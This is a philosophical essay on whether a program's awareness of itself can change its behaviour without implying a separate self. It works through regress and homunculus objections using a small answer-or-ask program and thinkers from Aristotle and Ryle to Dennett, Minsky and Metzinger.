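# Can a program's awareness of itself change what it does, without a separate self?

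## The question and a small program that illustrates it

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think of the mind as a program that the brain runs, much as a computer runs software. People also notice things about their own minds and act on what they notice. For example, someone who learns that she forgets names starts writing them down. If the mind is a program, then in this case a program has learned a fact about itself and then behaved differently.

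The program, the person or the brain could have done the influencing, but each answer raises a problem. A program only does what its rules and input dictate, and it is not clear what the noticing adds to that. If the person found out how her program works and steered it accordingly, then she is something other than the program, which contradicts the theory. The brain is a physical object whose cells drive one another according to physical law, and this seems to happen without anyone needing to notice anything. *Who shoves whom around inside the careenium?* (Hofstadter, 1982) treats this as a question about what the word "I" means.

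### Programs, models and minds

Strictly, a program is a fixed set of rules that determines a system's next state and output from its present state and input. An execution is a run of the program, step by step, on physical hardware. Rules alone do nothing, so a chess program printed out and left in a drawer will never make a move. When people say that a program did something, they mean that an execution of it did.

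A self-model is a part of a system that represents the system itself, such as its rules, its present state or its habits. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott points out that a machine that uses models to predict how things will behave can also model itself. He gives everyday examples. A computer that keeps an inventory of office furniture may list itself, and may note that a smaller computer will replace it in six months. A robot may use statistics about how much it stands to gain from further planning, and stop planning when the gain no longer justifies the time. Neither machine has anything close to a full model of itself. McDermott remarks that a spacecraft could model itself as a single rigid cylinder even if its real shape were more complicated.

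He also describes a robot that stands next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot's model of the room includes a symbol for the robot itself. The model predicts that the bomb will destroy the robot unless the robot moves. Because the robot has a standing order to avoid damage, this prediction triggers a search for a better plan, and the robot rolls out of the room.

Dualism is the view that the mind or the self is something over and above the physical system. Physicalism is the view that the physical facts fix everything about the mind. Philosophers often use the word supervenience to describe how higher-level facts, such as those about the mind, relate to lower-level physical facts. Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level facts when they cannot change unless the lower-level facts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies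 an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy is still a forgery and will sell for less at auction, but it must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that nothing can change mentally without changing physically.

Supervenience, the claim that the mental cannot change without a physical change, does not by itself establish physicalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone, including Cartesian dualists, accepts some version of this claim, but they disagree about how strong the "cannot" is. A dualist may hold that the laws of nature happen to tie every mental change to a physical one. A physicalist usually makes the stronger claim that no laws could allow a physical duplicate of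 a conscious person to have no experience at all.

The word "awareness" can mean functional awareness or phenomenal consciousness. Functional awareness is having information about oneself available for reasoning, report and control, whether or not one feels anything. Phenomenal consciousness is there being something it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or having a toothache. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), which separated experience from access-consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational guidance of speech and action. Functional awareness is access-consciousness of information about oneself.

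Block illustrates the difference with two cases. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have a blind area where they report seeing nothing, yet they can reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt these guesses himself, so that the knowledge of a line pops into his thoughts. He could reason and talk about the line without the experience of seeing it. In the reverse case, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block says she was experiencing the noise all along but could not make use of it until noon. Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, accepts the distinction because one can imagine either kind of consciousness without the other. It is harder to say whether this ever happens, and Block admitted that he knew of no certain case of access without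 experience.

### A program that answers or asks

For example, a program might receive questions and, for each one, either answer or ask for help. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2, and asking earns 0. The program keeps a record of how often it is right on the current kind of question. Before choosing, it uses that record to calculate the average score it would get by answering.

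Suppose the record is 60%. Answering then earns 1 point six times in ten and loses 2 points four times in ten, for an average of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points per question. Asking is worth 0, so the program asks. If the record is 80%, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the program answers. For any record p, answering is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is above zero only when p is more than two-thirds.

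Scoring rules of this kind are in real use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating one in the instructions of tests for language models, the systems behind chatbots. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the test-taker's confidence is above t. (The paper pairs a penalty of 2 with a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives a penalty of 3 for that threshold. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds, as in the program above.) India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT have used similar rules for people. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers a language model +1 for a right answer, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence is 70%.

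A system that is told the rule may not act on it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt. It mentions an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, who reported that their method did not produce different behaviour for different targets. The small program avoids this problem because its rules specify what to do with the record.

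The record is about the program because it tallies the program's own successes and failures. It is also part of the program, since the program's rules write and read it and the figure is stored in the program's own memory. The record changes what the program does. If two copies of the program are given the same question, with the record at 60% in one and 80% in the other, one asks and the other answers. Both copies have the same rules, including the instruction to consult the record, and only the stored figure differs.

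The program decides whether to ask for help based on its recorded accuracy, not its actual accuracy. If it is right 80% of the time but its record stands at 60% after an early run of bad luck, it will ask for help that it doesn't need. The decision also depends on how answers are scored. If wrong answers carry no penalty, as in the great majority of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, guessing is never worse than asking and is better whenever there is any chance of being right. The program would then answer whether its record stood at 80%, 60% or 5%. It would still have an accurate record of itself, but the record would not affect what it did.

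### Three objections

The regress objection is that self-awareness may require an endless series of further awareness. The program has a record of its answers. If being aware of its answers consists in having that record, then being aware of the record presumably takes a second record, of how reliable the first one is, being aware of the second takes a third, and so on. This regress is vicious if the first step cannot happen until all the others have, because a finite mind could then never become aware of anything. In McDermott's version of the difficulty, a robot that tries to predict itself by reading its own program eventually reaches the line that tells it to read its own program.

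Something also has to read the recorded figure of 60%, understand what it means and decide to ask for help. Whatever does that seems already to have the understanding that the account was meant to explain. Philosophers call such a reader a homunculus, an inner agent that a theory introduces to explain a mental ability but that needs the same ability itself. If the reader is outside the program, the account is implicitly dualist. Even McDermott, who is sympathetic to self-models, warns that a careless description makes the self-model the spectator in what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "Cartesian theater", an inner show with someone watching.

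Even if we set both of those worries aside, the record may still seem to have no effect. When the program asks for help, each transistor that switches does so because of the voltages around it. An engineer who traced every voltage could explain the output without mentioning that some of the charges in memory are a record of past success. The same seems to be true of brains. The causal closure of the physical is roughly the principle that physical events never need a non-physical cause. Given this principle, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and the Explanatory Primacy of the Physical* concludes, in its discussion of Davidson, that every event must have a physical explanation. That appears to leave nothing for the self-model to cause. Epiphenomenalists accept this result and hold that physical causes produce mental states, which cause nothing themselves. The neurologist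 Roger Sperry held instead, in *Mental Phenomena as Causal Determinants in Brain Functions*, that mental events are causes in the brain, and he denied that this made him a dualist.

### What the example leaves open

The program only partly meets the definition of functional awareness. Its record of right and wrong answers clearly guides control, and the program could report the record if a programmer added a line to print it. But Block requires that a content be free for use as a premise in reasoning, and the program uses the record in only one calculation. It cannot go on to infer that it needs practice, or that some other program would do better. It seems fair to call the record a very small case of functional awareness, or perhaps an ingredient of one. Some people would refuse it even that. Block reports the philosopher Georges Rey's observation that ordinary laptops scan themselves in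 various ways and nobody thinks of them as conscious. Block responds that a laptop may well have consciousness in the thin sense of internal scanning and still lack experience.

The arithmetic has no bearing on whether the program feels anything. Hardly anyone would suppose that a program this small does, but philosophers disagree about what one would have to add to make it feel. McDermott thinks a rich enough self-model would be sufficient, one that represents sensations as having qualities that resist analysis and the system's own decisions as exempt from causal laws. He concedes that the evidence for this does not exist yet. Block thinks it is a mistake to identify experience with any kind of self-monitoring, since dogs and babies presumably feel pain without elaborate models of themselves. He also complains that writers on consciousness keep observing that available information guides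 behaviour and then crediting experience for the effect. It is easy to make the same mistake about self-awareness, because an experiment in which people or machines act on information about themselves is evidence about functional awareness, and a further argument is needed to show that feeling has any effect.

There are several kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument can test whether the three objections follow from the claim that a program acts on information about itself. Mathematical proofs establish what a program can contain or predict about itself, and working programs demonstrate such designs. Experiments on people measure whether self-monitoring alters decisions. Researchers have begun to look for the same effect in artificial networks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, they had language models grade their confidence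 in answers the models had already given.

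## The argument that awareness of awareness never ends

Someone who looks up at a clear sky sees blue, and she is normally also aware that she is seeing it. According to the regress objection, she must then be aware of that awareness too, and so on without end. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A mental state is conscious only if the person who has it is aware of it.
2. Being aware of a state takes a further mental state, distinct from it, that is about it.
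3. This further state must itself be conscious.
4. So anyone with one conscious state has infinitely many.
5. A finite mind cannot have infinitely many states at once.
6. So a finite mind has no conscious states.

People do have conscious states, so at least one of the assumptions (1, 2, 3 and 5) is false. The argument needs all four. If a state can be conscious without anyone being aware of it, the seeing can be conscious without a second state. If a state can be an awareness of itself, no second state is needed either. If the awareness can be unconscious, the series can end with that awareness. And if a mind could hold infinitely many states, an endless series would be strange but not impossible.

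The argument also has a small gap, because two states might be about each other and so form a loop. Caston (2002), in *Aristotle on Consciousness*, closes it by assuming that a perception of a perception is also a perception of whatever the lower one perceives. If A and B are about each other, then A is also about what B is about, which is A itself. But under premise 2 no state is an awareness of itself, so the loop is ruled out.

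Some endless series are harmless. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that this is true, and so on forever, but snow's being white does not depend on the rest of the series. The regress of awareness is vicious because, on premises 1 to 3, the seeing is conscious only through a higher state that must already be conscious, and that state depends on another in turn.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) describes self-knowledge in a way that makes the series harmless. He says that much of the time we keep a sort of log of what we are doing, and could usually say what we have just heard or thought. But we can't consult it constantly, because then a knock on the door would set off a memory of the knock, then a memory of remembering it, and we would have no attention left for whatever happened next. For Ryle, knowing what one is doing is mostly being ready to say so if asked. A person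 can have this readiness at every level without having taken infinitely many steps, just as she can add one to any number without having counted them all.

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, rejects premise 1. As Caston reports his view, a state can be conscious even if we are not aware of the state itself, as long as it is about something, such as the sky. Block's example of someone who hears a pneumatic drill all morning but notices it only at noon would fit this view well. Caston suspects that the two sides use "conscious" in different senses. We can call a state conscious because it makes us aware of something, or because we are aware of the state. Dretske's reply works for the first sense, but a theory of self-awareness has to explain the second.

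### An act that includes awareness of itself

The oldest known reply denies premise 2, that awareness of a state requires a further state. Aristotle, in *De Anima (On the soul)*, asks whether we are aware of seeing by sight or by some other sense. If we use another sense, either the series of senses goes on forever or some sense in it perceives itself. And if we have to accept a sense that perceives itself, he says, "we ought to do this in the first case", which is sight. He also argues that the extra sense would have to perceive the colour as well as the seeing, so two senses would have the same object.

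Aristotle then raises a difficulty for his own answer. What we see is coloured, so if we see our own seeing, whatever does the seeing must be coloured too. He offers two replies. First, "perceiving by sight" covers more than seeing colours, since we also use sight to tell that it is dark. Second, the eye does in a sense become coloured, because it takes on the colour of the object without its matter.

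Caston points out that the Greek word translated as "sense" can also mean an act of perceiving, and he thinks the passage is mostly about acts. On this reading, Aristotle holds that a single act of seeing has two contents, the blue sky and the fact that one is seeing it, so awareness of seeing doesn't require an extra state. Caston compares this to division, where any number that divides another also divides itself.

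The regress argument shows that some perception perceives itself, but not that the first one does. Someone who believed in a special inner monitor could say that only the monitor perceives itself. Aristotle's other argument is meant to exclude this, since a monitor would perceive the blue a second time, and Caston remarks that we do not have a kind of double vision. But a monitor need not repeat what it monitors. For example, the program that answers or asks has a record of how often it was right, and that record contains none of its answers.

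Caston admits that the one-act view has a drawback, since it requires him to reject many philosophers' assumption that states with different contents must be different states. He says he can find no good argument for that assumption. The view also raises a problem about control, because if being aware of seeing just is the seeing, the awareness cannot act on the seeing to correct it. Caston says that no causal relation holds between them, and he allows that the event with the higher-order content might have the same causes and effects as the event with the ordinary content. When someone doubts her eyes and looks again, she seems to need a second state that is about the first. On Caston's reading, Aristotle allows such states but does not think ordinary consciousness consists in them.

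Aristotle may not have been discussing this regress at all. Trubowitz (2025), in *Aristotle on Perceptual Self-Consciousness*, argues that "perceiving that we see" means noticing, through our eyes, that some external object is visible to us. A person lost in thought may miss an object right in front of her open eyes. Aristotle would then be asking whether noticing it requires a sense organ other than the eyes. If Trubowitz is right, later philosophers deserve more of the credit for the one-act reply, but this does not affect whether the reply works.

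The main philosopher to address this argument is Franz Brentano (1838–1917). According to Textor's *Brentano on Consciousness*, he began in 1867 with the view that we perceive our mental acts by an inner sense, and later moved away from it. *Husserl's reception of Brentano's inner consciousness* describes his example of hearing a sound. Brentano saw that if a new act makes the hearing conscious, that act will need another to make it conscious. He took seriously the idea of an unconscious consciousness, which he did not think self-contradictory, because it seemed able to stop the series. He eventually decided that the hearing is about the sound and also, secondarily, about itself. Seron (2021), in *Consciousness and Representation*, explains that since there is only one act, we can separate these two directions in thought but not in reality. Seron adds that some commentators reject this reading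 of Brentano.

A review of Textor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how the regress may return. If the awareness is linked to the hearing by being about it, then we must presumably know of this link too. The link becomes a third object, which requires another awareness. Textor answers that the awareness is about the hearing and itself together, which leaves nothing for a further act to be aware of.

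This answer seems to stop the series, because a thing can be about itself without outside help. The sentence "This sentence is in English" is an example. But that sentence is not aware of anything, so self-awareness must involve more than being about oneself. Brentano needs to say what the hearing has that the sentence lacks, and he cannot answer "consciousness", because consciousness is what he set out to explain.

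Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), denied that the act is an object of any awareness, even its own. In his example, a man counting the cigarettes in his case is attending to them and not to himself, but if someone asks what he is doing, he says at once that he is counting. Sartre concluded that the man was aware of counting all along without observing it, and called this awareness pre-reflective. The man can also examine his counting, which takes a second act, but he doesn't have to. Many later phenomenologists, who study experience from the point of view of the person having it, take a similar view. PhilPapers, an online bibliography, lists a 2004 critique by Dan Zahavi of recent philosophers who follow Brentano.

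Sartre avoids the regress, but he says more about what basic self-awareness isn't than about what it is. Defenders of higher-order theories, which explain consciousness by mental states about other mental states, complain that philosophers who make consciousness a built-in feature of a state usually have to leave it unexplained. The counting example is also weaker than it looks, because a man who kept a log in Ryle's sense would answer the question just as quickly. On Ryle's account, he needs only the ability to report his counting, not an awareness accompanying it, so it is hard to see how the quick answer could decide between the two views.

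### Stopping at an unconscious thought

The American philosopher David Rosenthal accepts that awareness of a state requires a further state, but denies premise 3, that this further state must be conscious. On his higher-order thought theory, seeing blue is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that she is seeing blue. She need not be aware of having this thought. If she has another thought about it, it too becomes conscious, but sooner or later she reaches a thought she is not aware of, and the series ends. Caston finds an early form of this answer in Thomas Hobbes's objections to Descartes and in Leibniz.

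Ryle had described this way out in 1949 as an embarrassment for his opponents, who defined the mental as whatever is conscious. He asked whether someone who is conscious of drawing an inference is also conscious of being conscious of it. If she always is, every mental state has infinitely many "onion-skins of consciousness". If she isn't, the outermost layer of consciousness is itself unconscious, and "conscious" cannot be part of the definition of "mental". He used a similar argument against the idea that we learn about our minds by inwardly watching them. We can attend to only so many things at once, so we cannot watch every act of inward watching. Rosenthal can accept all this because he never thought that everything mental was conscious.

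Rosenthal's theory has the advantage of explaining consciousness through something more familiar, thoughts about things. A common objection is that thinking about a stone does not make the stone conscious, so it is unclear why thinking about a mental state should make that state conscious. Caston describes two replies. Rosenthal says that a state does not change when it becomes conscious; its owner merely becomes aware of it. Caston answers that a stone does not change either when someone becomes aware of it, so the stone would be conscious too. Others say that only mental states can become conscious in this way, but Caston thinks this names the problem without solving it.

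The more serious problem is that the thought can be wrong, since it is separate from the state it is about. Suppose a woman sees green but thinks she is seeing red. If her experience is of red, the thought alone determines what it is like, and the seeing contributes nothing. If her experience is of green, the thought doesn't determine what it is like, and it is no longer clear what role the thought plays.

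The problem gets worse if she has the thought but isn't seeing anything. If it is for her exactly as if she were seeing red, then she has a conscious experience with no seeing for the thought to make conscious, so consciousness is not a relation between two states. If there is nothing it is like for her, then having the thought is not enough for experience, and defenders of the theory have to explain what an actual seeing would add. According to Caston, a defender might accept that such empty thoughts can occur and try to present this as a strength of the theory. He finds it grossly counterintuitive to say that someone is aware of a mental state that doesn't exist. On the one-act view this can't happen, because the awareness and the state are the same thing, though one could still be wrong about what the state is like.

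These cases are much less of a problem for functional awareness than for a theory of what it is like to be in a state. Suppose the answer-or-ask program starts with a record of 50% before it has answered any questions. The figure describes a history that does not exist, but it still makes the program ask for help. If the record changes only when the program answers, it will keep asking forever and never get the results that could correct the figure.

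### Ryle on intelligent action

Ryle has another regress argument, which is about action and would apply even if nobody were conscious of anything. He was attacking what he called the "intellectualist legend", the belief that to act intelligently is to first consider a rule and then carry it out. According to the legend, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from it. Ryle objected that considering a rule is also something we can do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, then the considering would need one too, and nobody could ever begin.

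Ryle shows how this would happen in practice. A man about to rescue someone from drowning has to think of a relevant maxim from the thousands he knows, not a cooking recipe. If choosing sensibly meant first reflecting on how to choose, he would also have to reflect on how to do that reflecting. Then he has to apply the general maxim to his particular situation. A soldier can agree with every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still be a bad general, because learning more principles won't make him good at applying them.

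This regress is vicious because each act would have to wait for an earlier one. The argument does not show that thinking ahead is useless, though. Ryle agrees that people often plan before they act and that a chess player may need time to do so, but he denies that an act gets all its intelligence from the planning. So self-monitoring can still improve what someone does, as long as she does some of its steps without first considering how to do them.

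A defender of rules could accept this and say that we use our knowledge of a rule without separately considering it, or that the right rule usually comes to mind automatically. I know of no way to apply Ryle's regress to either version, since both give up the claim that every intelligent act needs an earlier one.

The answer-or-ask program works in this way. It looks up its record because its rules require it to. It does not first consider whether this is wise, or search its memory for the most relevant figure, because the programmer has already made those choices. Ryle might therefore say that the intelligence is the programmer's. He notes that a good clock keeps time and a trained seal performs its tricks perfectly, but we call only the people responsible for them intelligent. For him, an intelligent agent is ready to notice and correct its own lapses. The program does this to a very small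 extent, since it asks for help after a run of wrong answers. Whether or not that counts as intelligence, the program can start looking up its record.

### The elusiveness of "I"

Ryle's other argument concerns what he calls the "systematic elusiveness" of "I". It begins with higher order actions, his term for actions that concern other actions, such as mocking, applauding or correcting them. Children learn to do these things to other people and then to themselves. A child who has taken and given orders eventually finds he can give himself an order and obey it. For Ryle, self-control is one person managing another in the ordinary way, except that the same person plays both parts.

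A comment on one's own behaviour is a higher order action, and Ryle argues that it can never be a comment on itself, so it always leaves out the person's act of making it. She can comment on that act afterwards, but then she leaves out the new comment. Ryle imagines a singing teacher who criticises his pupil by mimicking each word the pupil sings, then tries to do the same to himself. He can't get past the first word of the song, because every imitation is another sound to imitate. He can imitate any of these sounds in turn, but however fast he goes, there is always one left.

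Ryle thinks this explains why people feel that they could describe last year's self completely while today's self keeps slipping away. Their latest act of looking is not yet among the things they have looked at, which doesn't mean they have failed to find some mysterious inner object. He says the same about prediction. Someone who tries to predict what she will do next has to leave out the effect of making the prediction, and this may be enough to make the prediction wrong.

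It seems that a comment can sometimes cover itself. Ryle says that the last entry in a diary always leaves its own writing unrecorded, but a diarist can write "I am writing this entry at noon". Brentano's act of hearing, which is about itself as well as the sound, would be another counterexample if there are such acts. Ryle's argument is stronger when applied to checking and correcting. A diarist can't include in an entry the mistakes she will find when she rereads it. Finding them takes a later act, which may contain mistakes of its own.

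For control, this means that any act of self-correction can itself be corrected. The series is endless, but this is harmless. Ryle compares it to book reviewing, where someone can review a review and someone else can review that, but the first review is complete even if nobody ever reviews it.

The program's record is also always one step behind, so a mistake can affect only later choices. Suppose the program has been right 8 times out of 10. It answers the next question because 80% is above the break-even point of two-thirds. The record cannot include the result of that answer, which does not exist yet. If the answer is wrong, the record drops to 8 out of 11, or about 73%, and the program still answers the next question. After another mistake, the record is 8 out of 12, which is exactly two-thirds, so answering is now worth no more than asking.

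The program doesn't need a record of having read its record. A programmer could add one, and some additions of this kind would be useful. For example, an 80% success rate is much more trustworthy after 1,000 answers than after 5, so she could have the program count its answers and ask for help until it has given twenty. She could then track how well the limit of twenty works, and so on. At each level she can decide whether the improvement is worth the effort, and the levels below will run whether or not she adds another.

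Arguments about regress can therefore show that self-awareness does not require an infinite stack of states, but not that the awareness has any effect. When wrong answers carry no penalty, the program has the same finite number of levels, yet its record doesn't change what it does. Rosenthal, who has perhaps the simplest way of ending the regress, doubts that being conscious makes a mental state much more useful.

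## The charge that a self-aware program hides a second self

The answer-or-ask program can consult its record without an endless stack of further records, but a critic may still ask who is doing the consulting. She argues that if the program's awareness of itself is part of the program, it adds nothing, because the program merely does what it was going to do. If the awareness isn't part of the program, then something outside the program is steering it, which is dualism. She concludes that anyone who thinks self-awareness makes a difference must believe in a second self.

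An engineer who watches a program and corrects it is outside the program, and this doesn't imply dualism. But on the theory under attack, a person's whole mind is a program that the brain runs, so anything else in the brain that steered the person by rules would be part of that program. A self outside the program would have to be something more than the brain and the program it runs, and that would be dualism.

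### What the program was going to do

Suppose the program's record is 60% and it asks for help. "It was going to ask anyway" can mean that asking was the only possible outcome given the rules, the question and the 60% record, which is true. *Hardwired Freedom* (Lenart, 2007) makes the general point that two identical computers in the same state will always turn the same input into the same output. "It was going to ask anyway" can also mean that the program would have asked whatever its record was. This is false, because the record is part of the state, and at 80% the program answers.

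The first half of the dilemma works only if we switch from the true reading to the false one. An ancient argument for laziness contains the same mistake. A sick man refuses to call a doctor because, he says, he will either recover or not. But even if he is certain to recover, he may recover because the doctor comes.

"The program did it" and "its self-model made the difference" answer different questions. If two programs are running on a computer, we may want to know which one requested help, and then what that request depended on. If a car skids because its tyres are worn, the car skidded and the tyres made the difference. The tyres had an effect even though they are part of the car.

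In an everyday sense, the program does change what it was going to do. If a few wrong answers push its record below two-thirds, it asks for help with questions it was going to answer itself, though its rules stay the same. The woman who starts writing down names has also changed in this sense, and she doesn't need to escape her program to do so.

The critic would be right about some programs. If a programmer deleted the line that consults the record but left the program tallying its results, the record would be idle. To find out whether a piece of self-knowledge matters, we have to change it, leave everything else alone and see whether the behaviour changes. (Whether the credit should go to the record or to the electrical charges that store it is a separate problem.)

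### Sentences that bring in an outsider

Some things people say do require a second self. One example is "I saw what my program would do and overrode it". If "my program" means everything that determines how the speaker behaves, then the "I" that overrode it must be something else. On this reading the sentence also contradicts itself. The program's output is whatever the speaker ended up doing, so if she did something other than what she foresaw, she predicted the output wrongly and never saw what her program would do.

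She probably meant something more modest. Suppose a programmer divides the answer-or-ask program into two parts. A quick part drafts an answer to every question, and a checking part then looks up the record and discards the draft if the record is too low. Asked for the capital of Australia, the quick part drafts "Sydney". The record for geography is 60%, so the checking part discards the draft and the program asks for help. The checking part has blocked a draft that would otherwise have become the output, which we could describe as the program seeing what it was about to do and stopping itself. So "what my program would do" means what one part of it would have done alone.

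People sometimes seem to work like this. Minsky's 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models* describes someone who has memorised the rules of musical notation and plays a piece very slowly, working out each note from the rules. With practice she stops referring to the rules and plays faster. Minsky points out that playing slowly lets her examine the next step before she takes it. She can catch a wrong note because of the way she is playing, without anyone else watching.

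The outsider can also appear as a victim, as in "my program made me do it". Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gives an example in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*. An empty stomach releases a hormone called ghrelin, which acts on brain cells and makes people want food. Someone who learns this may feel that she doesn't really want food and that the ghrelin is controlling her. But the ghrelin is part of how she comes to want food, and there is no other self in her that didn't want it.

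Most sentences with "I" don't imply a second self. For example, "I noticed I was tired, so I stopped driving" can be about the whole person. Byrnes is stricter, and to describe what is really going on, he would replace "I want to go to the zoo" with something like "the idea of going to the zoo is motivating". Rephrasing like this is useful for anyone who suspects that a theory assumes an inner agent, but the dilemma doesn't force us to talk this way all the time.

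These translations lose one claim the speaker may have been making, that she could have let the draft through even if every part of her program, and everything acting on it, had been exactly the same. No account of one part acting on another can preserve that claim. Some philosophers think it is true, and their arguments come up below.

### The man inside and how to get rid of him

A theory can avoid dualism and still have a homunculus. The usual example is an explanation of vision in which light forms an image on the retina, nerves carry it inward, and someone in the brain looks at it. We then have to explain how that viewer sees. If he has a smaller image and a smaller viewer inside him, we have a regress, and if we don't say how he sees, we haven't explained vision. This is the homunculus fallacy, whether the viewer is made of soul or of brain cells. It would be the same mistake to say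 that the program's record works because something inside the program understands it.

Ryle attacked the dualist version, which he called, with deliberate abusiveness, "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". On this view, the body is a machine and the mind is a second thing inside it, which moves the body through what Ryle called "para-mechanical" processes. These resemble mechanical processes but aren't physical. Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, illustrates the confusion with a man whose bank tells him he is £200.43 overdrawn. The man decides that the bank must be storing that amount of "anti-cash" and worries about what sort of container can hold it. He expects that when he pays in £300.46, the cash and anti-cash will annihilate each other, leaving £100.03.

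The man mistakes his balance for a thing in the vault, when it is a summary of what the bank will do, such as how much it will pay out and what it will charge him. Ryle thought much of our talk about minds was like this. To call someone vain is to say what she tends to do in various situations, and we don't need to find the vanity inside her.

Ryle's account gets rid of many ghosts, but it doesn't explain how people manage to behave as they do. Ryle left that question to scientists and thought the answer would shed little light on his own questions. Dennett thinks Ryle was too optimistic about this and calls many of his analogies glib. He also quotes A. J. Ayer's 1970 verdict that Ryle had curtailed the ghost's movements but "it still walks". A Rylean would say that the answer-or-ask program tends to ask for help when it is unreliable. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how the program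 does this, and an attempt to explain it can easily bring back an inner agent.

The idea of a separate self can return in the form of what Dennett called the Cartesian theatre in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Descartes held that the soul and the body interact at the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Many people have dropped the soul but still picture a place in the brain where everything comes together on a kind of stage, and where an inner viewer watches and gives the orders. A self-model is an obvious thing to put on this stage. If we say that the brain builds a picture of the person and then *she* looks at it and decides what to do, we have left all the deciding to the viewer.

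Dennett's remedy is to divide the inner agent's job among several less intelligent agents, and to keep dividing the jobs until they are so simple that a machine can do them. In the answer-or-ask program, the inner agent's job would be to decide whether to trust herself. That job divides into looking up a number p, working out 3p − 2, checking whether the result is above zero and choosing one of two outputs. Each of these divides into operations on ones and zeros, and each of those into switches, which need no understanding of what a record is to turn on when, say, both of their inputs are on.

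At a computer's lowest level, nobody is following rules. Lenart cites the philosopher David Cole, who argues that a computer's processor doesn't literally manipulate ones and zeros. It is a physical system whose changes match the steps that the rules prescribe. Engineers designed it this way, so nobody has to read the rules while it runs. Minsky later proposed that human minds work in a similar way. According to Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*, he described the mind as made of simple mindless elements, which he called "agents", with no single self or control centre.

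The remedy fails if any of the smaller agents still needs the whole ability. A diagram of the mind with a box marked "evaluates the self-model and decides" still has a homunculus inside that box. The remedy also fails if the agents are simple but need an intelligent one to tell them when to start. In the answer-or-ask program, the order of the steps determines when each one starts. The remedy shows that self-monitoring can work without a hidden monitor, but we don't know how ours does, because nobody has a complete breakdown of this kind for human self-awareness.

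Dividing up a program's work answers the charge as it applies to abilities, but it may not help with experience. If someone asks who feels the embarrassment of a wrong answer, dividing up the work of detecting and correcting the error does not obviously answer her. Dennett thought that once we had explained everything a mind does, nothing would be left to explain. Philosophers who disagree can accept the whole breakdown and say that he has explained only functional awareness.

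### Why a separate self seems real

Minsky tried to explain why nearly everyone seems to find an inner agent if there isn't one. For him, a model of something is whatever we can use to answer questions about it. A man who tells us his height uses his model of himself. If we ask him what *kind* of thing he is, he has to describe that model, so he uses a model of the model. Minsky thought that our models of ourselves come roughly in two parts, one about the body as a physical object and the other about goals, meanings and social life. When the man looks at his self-model, he notices the two parts and mistakes this division in the model for a division in himself, so he reports that he has a mind as well as a body.

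We keep the two parts separate because doing so is useful. When an object starts to move, we look for either a force or a purpose, and those searches are quite different. Minsky expected the division to survive even if science one day explained both parts in the same terms, just as chemistry has survived quantum theory. The basic concepts of physics are too remote to help us understand why a friend is annoyed.

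Minsky also explained why people believe in a will. When they look at how their minds work, they recognise rules in some regions but not in others. They could put the rest down to chance, but they dislike the thought of being controlled by chance as much as by rules. Minsky conjectured that this dislike comes from childhood, when we learn to resist being pushed around. So people add a third region, the will, which is neither rule nor chance. Nobody can say anything about what is in it, because anyone who finds a regularity there moves it to the region with rules. Minsky (1984) later wrote that people who say they know what they want but can't quite express it are similarly picturing a pure, simple self with well-defined wishes somewhere in the heart of the mind.

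In *Précis* (2005), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger summarises his theory that the brain has a model of the whole organism but cannot recognise it as a model, because introspection cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it. He calls such a model transparent because we see through it, as through a clean window, and experience ourselves rather than a representation of ourselves. He concludes that there are no selves, only organisms with models that they mistake for selves.

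Metzinger argues that a system without a self can misunderstand itself. He is replying to the objection that if there is no self, there is nobody to fool. His reply seems right for functional awareness. When an unlucky start leaves the answer-or-ask program with too low a record, the program misrepresents itself, but there is no second self inside it to be deceived. It is harder to be sure about the part of his theory that concerns what it is like to be someone.

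We can accept everything Metzinger says about the self-model without agreeing that there are no selves, because we could use the word "self" for the organism, which does exist. On his account, the self-model lets the organism treat some information as being about itself and represent its relation to things around it, for example that it is now reaching for a cup.

Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict exactly how his hand will move, but she can predict that the coffee will end up in his mouth. According to Byrnes, people make sense of such cases by assuming that the man contains a source of unpredictable behaviour that wants something. They notice the same pattern in their own minds. If the idea of going to the beach appeals to someone, plans she couldn't have predicted for getting there start to come to her, so she assumes that she, too, contains something that does the wanting.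 Byrnes calls this supposed thing the "Active Self". People also intuit that nothing else causes the Active Self to want what it wants, which is why attributing someone's wants to hormones can feel like an insult.

He uses this to explain why some desires feel like ours and others don't. A man lies in bed thinking that he wants to get up but the pillow is too soft. The thought of himself getting up is attractive, and so is the feel of the pillow. Both attractions are motives produced by his brain, but only the first involves a thought about himself, so he credits it to the Active Self and experiences the second as a force working against him.

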